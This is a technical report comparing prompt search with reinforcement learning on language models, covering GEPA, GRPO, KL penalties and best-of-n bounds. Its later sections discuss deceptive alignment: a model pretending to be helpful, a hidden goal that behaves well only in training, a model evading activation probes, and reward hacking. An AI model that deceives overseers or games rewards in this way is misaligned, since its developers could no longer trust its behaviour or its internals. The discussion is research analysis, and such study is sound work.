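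*Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) points out that InSPEcT depends heavily on the choice of two layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 combinations, and most give nonsense. Choosing the best combination by comparing its output with the right description requires already knowing the task. On a new collection of classification tasks, InSPEcT recovered none of the labels, even with layers chosen on similar tasks.

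They instead trained two copies of the model to translate soft prompts into text. One learned from thousands of soft prompts for classification, each paired with its task's labels, and recovered 80% of the labels on new tasks from the same collection. The other learned from soft prompts for a wider range of language tasks, each paired with the task's instructions. Used as prompts, its translations kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance on average. But the training rewards a translator for producing each task's official labels or instructions, not for mentioning a shortcut the soft prompt may have learned. A more fluent translation could therefore be less useful for finding faults than InSPEcT's cruder one.

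### Searching for prompts that are also fluent

If garbled prompts appear because the objective ignores readability, the remedy is to include it. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, do this with Bayes' rule. For a target answer a, the probability of a question q is

P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) P(q)

The researchers call P(a | q), the probability the model gives to the answer given the question, "confidence". They call P(q), the probability it gives to the question itself, "fluency". Suppose a garbled string has a confidence of 0.9 and a fluency of 10⁻⁶⁰, while a readable question has a confidence of 0.6 and a fluency of 10⁻²⁵. The garbled string has higher confidence, but the product of confidence and fluency is about 10³⁵ times larger for the readable question.

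The program draws samples from this distribution by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts with a question from a second model, trained to write questions backwards from their answers. At each step it proposes replacing, inserting or deleting tokens, and moves from q to the new question q′ with probability

min(1, [P(a, q′) Q(q | q′)] / [P(a, q) Q(q′ | q)])

Here P(a, q) is P(a | q) P(q), and Q(q′ | q) is the probability of proposing q′ from q. The program sometimes accepts a slightly worse question, which helps it explore.

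Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested this on 371 questions with a version of Llama-3.2-1B:

| Method | Confidence, compared with the original questions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, random start | Much higher | Very low |
| GCG with fluency term, random start | About the same | Low |
| GCG with fluency term, good start | Lower | Much better, but below the originals |
| BayesPrompt | Slightly lower | Closest to the originals |

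A language model judged which method's question was most likely to elicit the target answer. It chose BayesPrompt 329 times and the other three methods 23, 13 and 6 times. These counts exaggerate BayesPrompt's advantage, because the other methods started from random strings and the judge's instructions also rewarded natural wording. GCG with a fluency term came fairly close to BayesPrompt on both confidence and fluency when it had the same good starting point, so much of the improvement comes from where the search begins.

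Other work also found drawbacks to favouring fluent prompts. In the evil-twins experiments, a fluency penalty made the strings less strange but usually made their output less like the original prompt's. *ADAPT* (2026), which searches for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a model, found that heavier fluency penalties hindered the search. Even without a penalty, prompts that activated the feature more strongly tended to have a pattern that people could recognise more easily (a correlation of 0.645). A garbled prompt can therefore still be informative about a feature.

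A fluent prompt can also be misleading, because the fluency term makes a question resemble English but doesn't make it match what someone meant to ask. One BayesPrompt question that produced "Roger Federer" asked about an award for the world's best men's player in 2018, while the original asked who had won the most Wimbledon singles titles. Another asked about racing drivers worldwide and produced "Lewis Hamilton" instead of the target, "Sebastian Vettel".

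In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) separated readability from relevance by searching for readable prompts about tone, ritual or persona and rejecting any that contained words related to the task. With Qwen3.5-27B, the best of these prompts averaged 73% over seven benchmarks, compared with 68% for prompts that another program had optimised for each task. Some of the gain may come from answer format, since the ordinary prompts scored surprisingly badly on school mathematics for a model of this size.

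The same search found prompts that made models give even or prime numbers as answers without mentioning either, and these usually worked better than a direct instruction. Some prompts were loosely related to their effects, such as those that drew on themes of primacy and made models choose the first option. But someone reading a prompt about ritual would have little reason to expect even numbers, so a prompt's wording, however clear, doesn't by itself show what the prompt selects.

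## Is a search for prompts that scores only outputs reinforcement learning?

If a prompt's wording doesn't reliably predict its effect, one can try many prompts and keep those whose outputs score well, regardless of their wording. In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses actions, an environment returns a reward for each one, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Prompt search fits this description if choosing a prompt is the action, and the environment consists of the frozen model and the program that scores its outputs.

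Let q(z) be the probability that the search tries prompt z, and let r(y) be the score of output y. The search tries to maximise

J(q) = Σ q(z) R(z)

where R(z) is the average of r(y) over the outputs the model writes after prompt z. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a language model also maximises the average of r(y), but it changes the weights that produce y. The two share an objective, so prompt search is reinforcement learning in the standard sense of the term, even though the model's weights stay the same. They differ in which behaviours they can reach, and in how far a given amount of searching can move the model.

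### One step on three prompts

Suppose that prompts A, B and C lead to a right answer 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and that a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The search keeps a number θ for each prompt and chooses prompt z with probability

q(z) = exp(θ_z) / Σ exp(θ)

If all three numbers start at zero, each prompt has a probability of one third and the average reward J is 0.5. A policy-gradient step changes each θ in proportion to its effect on J, which works out as q(z) × (R(z) − J). With a step size of 5, the result is:

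| Prompt | Average reward R | Probability before | Gradient | New θ | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.333 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.186 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0.307 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.506 |

The average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.596. After many such steps, nearly all the probability would be on C.

A real search has to estimate the gradient from samples because the average rewards are unknown. Suppose it draws prompt C, the answer is right, and the search compares the reward of 1 with a baseline of 0.5. It then raises C's number by 5 × 0.5 × 2/3, or 1.67, and lowers each of the others by 5 × 0.5 × 1/3, or 0.83. A single update is very noisy, but the average over many draws is the step in the table.

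The same formula trains a model's weights if we replace the probability of the prompt with the probability of the output. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method of this kind, samples a group of answers to one question. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, it gets 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Training then makes the right answer's tokens more probable and the wrong answers' tokens less probable.

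### How search programs find prompts

The simplest programs choose among a fixed list of prompts, which is what statisticians call a bandit problem. A common rule is to try the prompt with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of trials and n is the number of trials for that prompt. Suppose that after 100 trials, one prompt has averaged 0.70 over 80 trials and another 0.62 over 20. Their values are 1.04 and 1.30, so the program tries the second prompt again, because its average is still very uncertain. A bandit program can't discover a prompt that isn't on its list. It also learns little when a model can answer nearly every question with any of the prompts, because random differences between questions then hide the small differences between prompts.

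*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a policy to write prompts. The policy was a small frozen language model with a trainable layer inserted near its output. It wrote prompts of two or five tokens, one token at a time. A second frozen model then did the task with each prompt, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called soft Q-learning used the reward to update the inserted layer. After training, the researchers kept the best prompt and discarded the layer.

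The rewards were too erratic to learn from at first, partly because some inputs are easier than others. For each input, the researchers therefore took each prompt's reward, subtracted the mean over a batch of prompts, and divided by the standard deviation. GRPO later normalized rewards in the same way over a group of answers to the same question.

With 16 training examples per class, the five-token prompts averaged 75.8% over seven classification datasets, compared with 68.6% for handwritten prompts and 69.5% for fine-tuning the whole model. Fine-tuning did better on other datasets with more classes. Deng and colleagues also tested a harder task, rewriting negative reviews as positive ones and vice versa. On this task, applying reinforcement learning to five tokens of prompt worked about as well as applying it to the model's weights, as DiRR does when it fine-tunes GPT-2. The learned prompts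 scored slightly higher on the main automatic measure (61.4 against 59.6), and DiRR scored slightly higher with human raters (4.72 against 4.63 out of 5).

Newer programs have a language model write the prompts, so they start from something sensible. The best known is GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe as evolution guided by reflection. It works on systems that may call a language model several times, each time with a different prompt:

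1. Start a pool that contains only the original prompts, and set aside some of the training examples for validation.
2. Pick a candidate from the pool. GEPA finds which candidates score highest on each validation example, drops any that another candidate beats overall, and picks at random from the rest, favouring those that lead on more examples.
3. Run the candidate on a few training examples. Record the full transcripts, the scores, and any written feedback from the scoring program, such as a compiler's error message.
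4. Give all this to a language model and ask it to work out what went wrong and rewrite one of the prompts.
5. Run the new version on the same few examples. If it scores higher, add it to the pool and score it on the validation examples.
6. When the budget runs out, return the candidate with the highest average validation score.

One system answers questions by searching for documents twice. The original prompt for the second search was only an instruction to write a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA expanded this into a page of advice, with instructions to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the summary covers a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

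The random choice in step 2 prevents the search from getting stuck on one good idea. On four tasks, always rewriting the best candidate raised the average score by 6.1 points, while GEPA's rule raised it by 12.4.

### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using the open model Qwen3 8B. They counted rollouts, each a scored run of the system on one example. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per task.

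| Task | Original | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without revealing private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
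| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA won on five of six tasks with far fewer rollouts. The paper's claim of up to 35 times fewer is based only on the rollouts GEPA needed to reach its best prompt, which numbered 678 for IFBench. GEPA's total rollout budget was 3 to 13 times smaller. It used most of those rollouts to validate candidates rather than to learn from them.

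The result doesn't show that GRPO had reached its limit. GRPO hardly improved scores on HotpotQA and slightly lowered them on IFBench, and Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. They trained with LoRA but report a similar result from training all the weights. GEPA also used more information, because it received transcripts and written feedback while GRPO received a single number. GRPO won only in competition mathematics, where general advice about the task is probably least useful, but that test has only 30 problems.

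Later work has mostly compared GEPA with other ways of searching for prompts. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) found that with 250 model calls, GEPA returned the original prompt unchanged in 15 of 21 runs. The paper also introduced a method that did as well with 250 calls as GEPA did with 1,000. GEPA's efficiency compared with GRPO therefore doesn't mean that it works with very few trials.

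A higher score does not necessarily mean better reasoning. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt included instructions to write only the final answer after the reasoning and to give exact values instead of decimals. Much of the gain came from right answers that the scoring program had rejected because of their format.

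GRPO can also search for prompts, so comparing GEPA with GRPO is not the same as comparing prompt search with reinforcement learning. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (Sayana, Todi and Jash, 2026) used GRPO to train a small Gemini model to write prompts for a larger, frozen one. On two of the three reasoning tasks, matching brackets and resolving ambiguous pronouns, the prompt writer also saw earlier prompts, their scores, and another model's written criticism of the failures. Its prompts scored 91% on the brackets, compared with 79% for GEPA's, but the difference on the pronouns was too small to be significant. On logic puzzles about liars, the prompt writer worked without this information, and its prompts scored 90%, compared with 68% for GEPA's. Each test set had fewer than 50 examples, so the sizes of these gains are uncertain.

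The two kinds of training can also share a budget of rollouts. *P²O* (2026) alternates between searching for prompts with GEPA and training the weights with GRPO, and counts the rollouts from both. With 5,000 training problems, six GRPO rollouts per problem plus a maximum of 10,000 for GEPA add up to 40,000, the same total as eight per problem for GRPO alone.

### Reinforcement learning as a Bayesian update

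Maximising reward alone has a drawback that has nothing to do with a bad reward. The best policy gives all its probability to the single highest-scoring text, or shares it among texts that tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀:

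J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a complete text and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all texts, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of π\*:

r(x) = β log [π\*(x) / π₀(x)] + β log Z

Now substitute this into the objective. The penalty contributes −β log [π(x) / π₀(x)] for each text, the terms in π₀ cancel, and what remains is

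J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum.

This has the form of Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) takes the place of the likelihood, and Z rescales the result. If the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, then π\* is exactly the original model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for this kind of training, and that we should see it as approximating a chosen distribution.

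A prompt is a limiting case of the same formula. Jermyn, who argued that some conditions on a text lie beyond any prompt, also showed that a suitable reward can reproduce any prompt. Choose the tokens the prompt would fix, and let

r(x) = λ × (number of those positions where x has the right token)

As λ grows, the optimum gives less probability to texts with any wrong token. Texts with every token right all get the same reward, so their relative probabilities don't change. In the limit, the optimum is the original model conditioned on the prompt.

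The four-text toy model at the start of this report shows how quickly this happens. Suppose β is 1 and the reward is λ for any text whose last word is "film".

| Text | Original | λ = 2 | λ = 10 | Conditioned on "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good film | 0.30 | 0.528 | 0.600 | 0.60 |
| bad film | 0.20 | 0.352 | 0.400 | 0.40 |
| good meal | 0.10 | 0.024 | below 0.001 | 0 |
| bad meal | 0.40 | 0.095 | below 0.001 | 0 |

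At the optimum, KL-regularised reinforcement learning can imitate every prompt, but some rewards lead to distributions that no prompt can produce. For example, a large reward for every text except "bad meal" leads to the conditional distribution that excludes only that text, and no choice of fixed words can do this.

An actual training run may stop well short of the optimum, or the network may be unable to represent it. If the model almost never produces a text that earns the reward, training has almost nothing to reinforce, so a reward for correctly factorising a huge number would be of little use. The derivation therefore doesn't show that a trained model is still a text predictor with some extra evidence.

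### The same penalty on a prompt writer

Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *Align-Pro*, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, applied this analysis to a model that rewrites the user's prompt before a frozen model answers it. They penalised the rewriter for moving away from its own starting distribution q₀. By the same derivation as before, the best distribution over prompts is

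q\*(z) = q₀(z) exp(R(z)/β) / Z

The formula looks the same, but the exponent now contains a prompt's *average* reward. It can therefore give more weight to better prompts, but it can't change the proportion of good to bad answers that a given prompt produces.

If prompts A, B and C from the earlier example start with equal probabilities and β = 0.25, the formula gives them probabilities of 0.07, 0.22 and 0.72, and the share of right answers rises from 50% to 70%. Applying Korbak and colleagues' formula to the answers instead, starting from the same 50%, raises the share to 98%. Without the penalty, the prompt search would reach at most 80%, because an average over prompts can't exceed the best prompt's reward.

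Because the weights are frozen, a prompt search can reach only the output distributions that the model already assigns to some prompt, or mixtures of them. This might not matter much in practice, since there are so many possible prompts that one may be nearly perfect. But improving the search can't produce a behaviour that no prompt elicits.

The restriction also has an advantage. Without a penalty, reinforcement learning on the weights tends towards a single text. If a prompt search settles on a single prompt, the model can still give varied answers to it, unless the prompt prevents that. When Sayana and colleagues work on a single task, they train their policy only to obtain one good prompt, and they found that the strength of the penalty made little difference.

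Trivedi and colleagues also derived a bound on how far the best rewriter falls short of reinforcement learning on the weights. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference in average reward is at most

D₁ + D₂ − β KL(q\* ‖ q₀)

D₁ is the distance between the fine-tuned model's answers and the frozen model's. D₂ measures how much the starting rewriter already changes the frozen model's answers. The last term grows as training moves the rewriter away from its starting point. With invented values of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 for the three terms, the rewriter would fall short by at most 0.3.

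They suggest that a rewriter can match fine-tuning if its divergence from q₀ reaches (D₁ + D₂)/β, which would make the bound zero. But that divergence depends on how the frozen model responds to prompts, so nobody can set it freely. If the rewritten prompts had no effect on the model's outputs, they would all earn the same reward, q\* would equal q₀, and the bound would stay at D₁.

Their experiments used PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, to train small models to rewrite prompts for larger frozen ones. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, answers to the rewritten prompts beat answers to the original prompts more often than they lost in 11 of the 12 combinations of models and datasets, and the other was a tie. Rewriting also got close to the average reward of a model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, as scored by a separate reward model. The experiments didn't compare rewriting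 with other ways of searching for prompts.

### Choosing the best of n prompts

Many searches simply generate some prompts and keep the best. To see how far this can move a model, we can start with best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose there are so many possible outputs that ties never happen. We can then replace each output's score by its rank, as a number u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n such numbers has a density of nuⁿ⁻¹, while a single draw has a density of 1 everywhere. The KL divergence between the two is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the winning outputs. Because log u averages −1/n for a winner, the divergence is

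log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.84 for 16 samples and 5.91 for 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound on the divergence, though researchers had often treated it as exact. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to contain repeats.

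*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses the data-processing inequality in its proof. Under this inequality, passing two distributions through the same process can't increase the KL divergence between them. The process can be random, as it is when a frozen model turns prompts into outputs.

The result for prompt search follows in two steps. Let q₀ be the distribution from which the program draws its n candidate prompts, and let qₙ be the distribution of the winner. Write m₀ and mₙ for the outputs that the frozen model produces from each. Then

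KL(mₙ ‖ m₀) ≤ KL(qₙ ‖ q₀) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The first inequality is the data-processing inequality, and the second is the best-of-n bound applied to prompts. The argument still holds when scores are noisy, because we can treat each prompt and its score as a single draw. The bound on the outputs is often very loose, since two prompts with quite different wording can have nearly the same effect.

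The bound limits the divergence from m₀, the outputs that a typical candidate prompt would have produced, but not the divergence from the model's behaviour with no prompt. Suppose the unprompted model answers in French once in a million times, and every candidate prompt asks for French and gets it. Even with n = 1, when there is no selection, the outputs have a divergence of at least 13.8 from the unprompted ones. Best-of-n sampling from the unprompted model would need at least 2.7 million samples to reach the same divergence.

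The number of prompts tried is therefore a poor measure of how far a search has changed a model's behaviour. A penalty that keeps a prompt writer's prompts close to its initial ones is a poor measure too, because it doesn't keep the outputs close to the original model's. A developer who wants to keep the outputs close could measure how far they diverge from the original model's and subtract that divergence from the score, as KL-regularised reinforcement learning does. The bound also covers only one round of selection, while GEPA uses the winners of earlier rounds to write new candidates, so its starting distribution changes between rounds.

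This change is important for the search to succeed. Mroueh proves that if rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average gain is at most σ√(2·KL). If the average rewards of the candidate prompts have such tails with σ = 0.1, choosing the best of 16 raises the expected reward by at most 0.19, and choosing the best of 1,000 by at most 0.34. Drawing more prompts of the same kind soon brings little benefit, so a program has to learn to write better ones.

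### Feedback in words

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) uses written feedback to improve a text. Its program keeps the best version so far and repeatedly asks a language model to improve it. An evaluator compares each new version with the best one, picks the better of the two, and explains why. The program keeps the winner and every explanation, so the next attempt can draw on all of them.

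On prompts, this did about as well as GEPA. With Qwen3 8B, it scored 60.0 on HoVer, compared with GEPA's 52.3, and was within about 2.5 points of GEPA on HotpotQA, IFBench and PUPA. The researchers took the GEPA and GRPO scores from Agrawal and colleagues' paper, so their table isn't an independent comparison of those two.

Their clearest evidence that the words themselves matter comes from a different problem, designing drug-like molecules as strings of text. These are the average scores over six target proteins, where higher is better:

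| What the language model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Comparisons with explanations | 9.91 |
| Comparisons only | 8.17 |
| Nothing (independent attempts, best one kept) | 8.13 |
| Explanations shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

Knowing only which molecule was better gave hardly any improvement over drawing many molecules and keeping the best. A comparison conveys at most one bit, whereas an explanation can identify which part of the molecule to change. The shuffled explanations show that extra text helps only if its content is right. These results may not hold for prompts, because the explanations for molecules included detailed chemical data.

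Prompt search that uses written feedback is still reinforcement learning. In both GEPA and *Feedback Descent*, the feedback helps the program propose better candidates, but scores or comparisons alone determine which ones survive, so the program is still maximising reward. Reinforcement learning that changes weights can also use written feedback. The prompt writer of Sayana and colleagues learned up to 2.4 times faster with written criticism than without it, although its final scores were only modestly higher.

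GEPA's language model reads transcripts but has no access to the network's activations. It can detect that an answer went wrong after a certain step and propose an explanation, which the program tests only by checking whether the score improves.

### Prompts that people can read and move

A prompt search produces a text, whereas reinforcement learning on the weights changes a very large number of them. One can delete the text to get back exactly the original model, or try it on another model. Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA had found for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score rose from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 when GEPA optimised prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

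Whether people can read the prompts depends on how the program generates its candidates. Deng and colleagues' policy learned prompts such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either" for rewriting reviews. When they restricted the policy to fluent text, it found prompts such as "I love my life (", and the score for preserving the review's content fell from 72 to 52. GEPA's prompts are readable because a language model writes them as instructions.

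Readable instructions can still have unexpected effects. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's reward so that it searched for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail. The prompts could not contradict the task or leave out anything the model needed. The resulting prompt kept the formatting instructions for the answer and added trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils. Accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model ended most responses by copying the answer placeholder instead of filling it in.

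A long prompt makes it harder to tell which instructions affect the score. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) shortens the prompts GEPA finds and records how much reward each shorter version keeps. This could help a reader find the few instructions that matter, including any that earn the reward by exploiting a flaw in it.

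## Does reinforcement learning do more than select among what the model already predicts?

A prompt can only draw on what a model's weights already make possible. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so it could build something new, but Hubinger and colleagues consider the possibility that it often doesn't. Their *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which bases the reward on people's judgements of the model's answers. According to the hypothesis, the trained model still predicts text, and the reward has only added a condition to its predictions, such as "the following answer is helpful". The main alternative is that training has produced an agent, a system that chooses outputs to serve a goal.

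They call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain". Korbak and colleagues' derivation of the optimum as a Bayesian update gives it some support, although a real training run may not reach that optimum.

### How a predictor could become an agent

To predict what people write, a network needs some machinery for working out how people pursue goals. If training then rewards helpfulness, the network might at first predict a very helpful person. But only the help earns reward, so gradient descent might remove the rest of the person and leave the goal-seeking machinery in direct control of the output. In this story, the result of training depends on what the network learned earlier. Hubinger and colleagues think the hypothesis is more likely to hold if training has this dependence, because the network starts out as a predictor. Developers could also help it remain a predictor by mixing ordinary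 text prediction into the training, or by penalising KL divergence from the original model.

They are more worried about a case in which the starting point matters little and training tends towards the simplest solution. A prompt supplies the condition as input, whereas training has to store it in the weights. "Satisfy human preferences" is a complicated condition. A simple goal of some other kind, together with the ability to work out which answers earn reward, might take less space to store. A system with such a goal would behave well in training only because doing so served that goal.

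Both stories are arguments about what gradient descent might favour, and neither comes with an experiment.

### One reward, several conditions

Even if the hypothesis is true, a developer may not know which condition the reward has imposed. A reward for pictures that contain a cat corresponds to a clear condition. But a reward for helpfulness fits both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", and Hubinger and his co-authors warn that the reward may not distinguish between them.

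A small KL penalty coefficient β can make this worse. Suppose the reward for a text is the logarithm of p, the probability that a rater approves of it. Under Korbak and colleagues' formula, the optimum multiplies each text's original probability by p^(1/β). This is a Bayesian update on one rater's approval when β = 1, but it is like an update on the approval of fifty independent raters when β = 0.02.

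Suppose, with invented figures, that a helpful character's answers always have a 90% chance of approval, while a pretender that writes whatever the rater wants to hear always has a 99% chance. The original model considers the helpful character a hundred times as likely. After an update with β = 1, the odds still favor the helpful character by about 91 to 1. With β = 0.02, the pretender's small advantage in reward counts fifty times as much as with β = 1, which multiplies its odds by 117 and makes it the more likely of the two. If their answers earned exactly the same reward, the update would leave the odds between them as they were in the original model.

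Hubinger and his co-authors suggest basing the reward on an estimated log probability of this kind, or at least limiting the reward's size, so that the update can't go too far. This would make the size of the update easier to understand, but we still wouldn't know which character it had favoured.

### Would a pure predictor be safer?

Nordby, who used soft prompts to measure how far a behaviour is from what a model normally does, argues that prediction and reward training push a network in different directions. Suppose the next word is "yes" 70% of the time. A network that predicts "yes" with probability 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611. If it predicted 0.9, because "yes" would serve some goal, its average loss would be 0.765, and training would push it back towards 0.7. A reward for saying "yes" would instead push the probability up, and with no KL penalty, the best policy says "yes" every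 time.

Nordby concludes that a well-trained predictor is *goal agnostic*. It can write the words of a character who has goals without having any itself. Conditioning the model preserves this property because it changes only the input, whereas reward training changes the weights and can make a goal part of what they compute.

In one of Nordby's examples, two models produce identical outputs. Developers trained the first for reward from probes that measure how truthful its activations look, and trained the second only to copy the first model's text. Nordby expects the first to look more truthful to the probes, because training optimised its internals against them. He describes the first model, but not the second, as "fighting" its developers a little.

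The argument suggests that a systematic bias in a model's predictions could be a sign of a goal. For example, a predictor fine-tuned to win at chess should become biased towards winning moves when it predicts recorded games. But a bias could also come from too little training, and Nordby acknowledges that a bias large enough to serve a goal might still be too small to notice. He adds that a very capable predictor might simulate a deceptive character in such detail that its output would be deceptive even though its prediction was accurate. The loss also rewards calibration only on text like the training data, so it gives much less assurance about calibration on an unusual prompt.

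The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner makes a similar argument about variety. In place of RLHF, he considers putting a human rating at the front of each training text and teaching the model to predict the text from the rating. A prompt that begins with a high rating should then produce good text. RLHF tends to remove any variation that might lower the score, while a model conditioned on ratings is still trained to match the range of texts that people rate highly. A user can also ask for a high but not extreme rating, which makes the model less likely to exploit the raters' mistakes. Steiner admits that the conditioned model has a harder problem to solve and tends to perform worse.

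A reader pointed out that the closest real case seemed to be a counterexample. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 learned by imitating highly rated samples, without an explicit reinforcement learning step, and its answers still lacked variety. People had blamed RLHF for this before they learned how OpenAI had trained the model. Steiner replied that training on the model's own rated outputs might amount to a reinforcement learning step, but OpenAI had released too few details to be sure.

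The same reader objected to the distinction itself, arguing that predicting text already imitates a policy, the one people followed when they wrote the internet. The reader added that both kinds of training produce a network that gives probabilities for the next token, so calling only one of them an agent adds nothing. Steiner answered that one can describe any process as an agent whose goal is to do what it does, but that this description explains nothing further about a text predictor.

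Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, doubts that anyone has stated the safety difference between imitation and training for reward precisely. He accepts the simple claim that an imitator won't deliberately do things its demonstrators wouldn't, while a model trained for reward may find creative and harmful ways to get it. He thinks people usually also mean that training for reward carries a higher risk of hidden goals, but he had not seen a clear argument for that. RLHF models sometimes say they don't want to be shut down, but he doesn't accept this as evidence of the higher risk.

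Christiano's objection seems right about the word "agent", which nobody in the debate defines well enough to test. But Nordby's probe example doesn't depend on that word. Two networks trained differently can produce the same text even though the internals of one are more reliable evidence than those of the other. This difference matters to anyone who wants to control a model by reading its activations.

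### What tuned models lose

If post-training only imposed a condition, a tuned model should still contain most of the original predictor. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared the perplexity of Llama 2 and OLMo models before and after RLHF. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of ten means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens.

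On nine collections of text, the tuned models had higher perplexity than the base models, even when the text came from chats with assistants. This result alone is consistent with the hypothesis, since a model conditioned on writing good answers should be worse at predicting everything else, just as the toy model conditioned on "film" gives no probability to texts about meals. It is harder to reconcile the hypothesis with the next result, in which the tuned models still did worse after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on each type of text. If tuning had only conditioned the original predictor and left it intact, a little more training should have brought it back. But a different training method might have recovered the ability, so the experiment doesn't show that it was gone.

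The tuned models also made much more confident predictions when continuing their own text. Their most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. On text written by people, their predictions were slightly less confident than the base models'.

Li and colleagues then sampled 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts. They restricted the base model's sampling so that both kinds of model used a similar variety of phrases overall. On average, the tuned model's most common run of ten words or word fragments appeared in 60% of its answers to a prompt. About a quarter shared a run of 25, roughly a sentence. When they lined up the answers, they found *anchor spans*, passages of at least 30 characters that recurred at the same place in at least a fifth of the answers. An explanation of the difference between Python and JavaScript would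 include the same few sentences in the same order, with more varied text in between. The base model's answers had no such structure.

They suggest that an agent needs this kind of repetition. To write a long, coherent answer, a model has to predict what it will write later, which is easier if it keeps returning to familiar passages. Planning this way conflicts with predicting real text, because a predictor has to preserve the text's uncertainty. The explanation is reasonable, but the study compared base models with fully post-trained ones, so it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes first.

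One finding supports the view that reinforcement learning mostly selects among what the model already predicts. A linear probe on the base model's activations predicted the tuned model's upcoming tokens better than a probe on the tuned model's activations predicted the base model's upcoming tokens. We would expect this if the tuned model mostly wrote a subset of what the base model could write.

### New abilities or sharper old ones?

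More recent work asks the question about reasoning, where a program can check the answer and give a reward of one or zero. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one try per problem, its average score rises from 16% to 45%. But if the model gets 256 tries per problem and needs only one success, the untrained model averages over 99%, while the trained model averages at most 50%. Training has made the model more likely to succeed on a single try but reduced the number of problems it can solve.

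*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that the range of problems models could solve often narrowed as training went on, and that the reasoning in the trained models' answers already lay within the base models' distribution. Six popular training algorithms performed about equally well, and none came close to making full use of what the base model could do. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new patterns of reasoning.

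A language model gives every string of tokens a probability above zero, so every answer is literally "within the distribution" even before reinforcement learning. But a proof of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of one half, would turn up only once in about 10³⁰¹ samples. If training made that proof likely, it would be odd to say that the model could already produce it. A more useful measure is how many samples the original model would need to produce the answer. A study that draws a few hundred samples can't rule out gains that the original model would need a billion samples to match.

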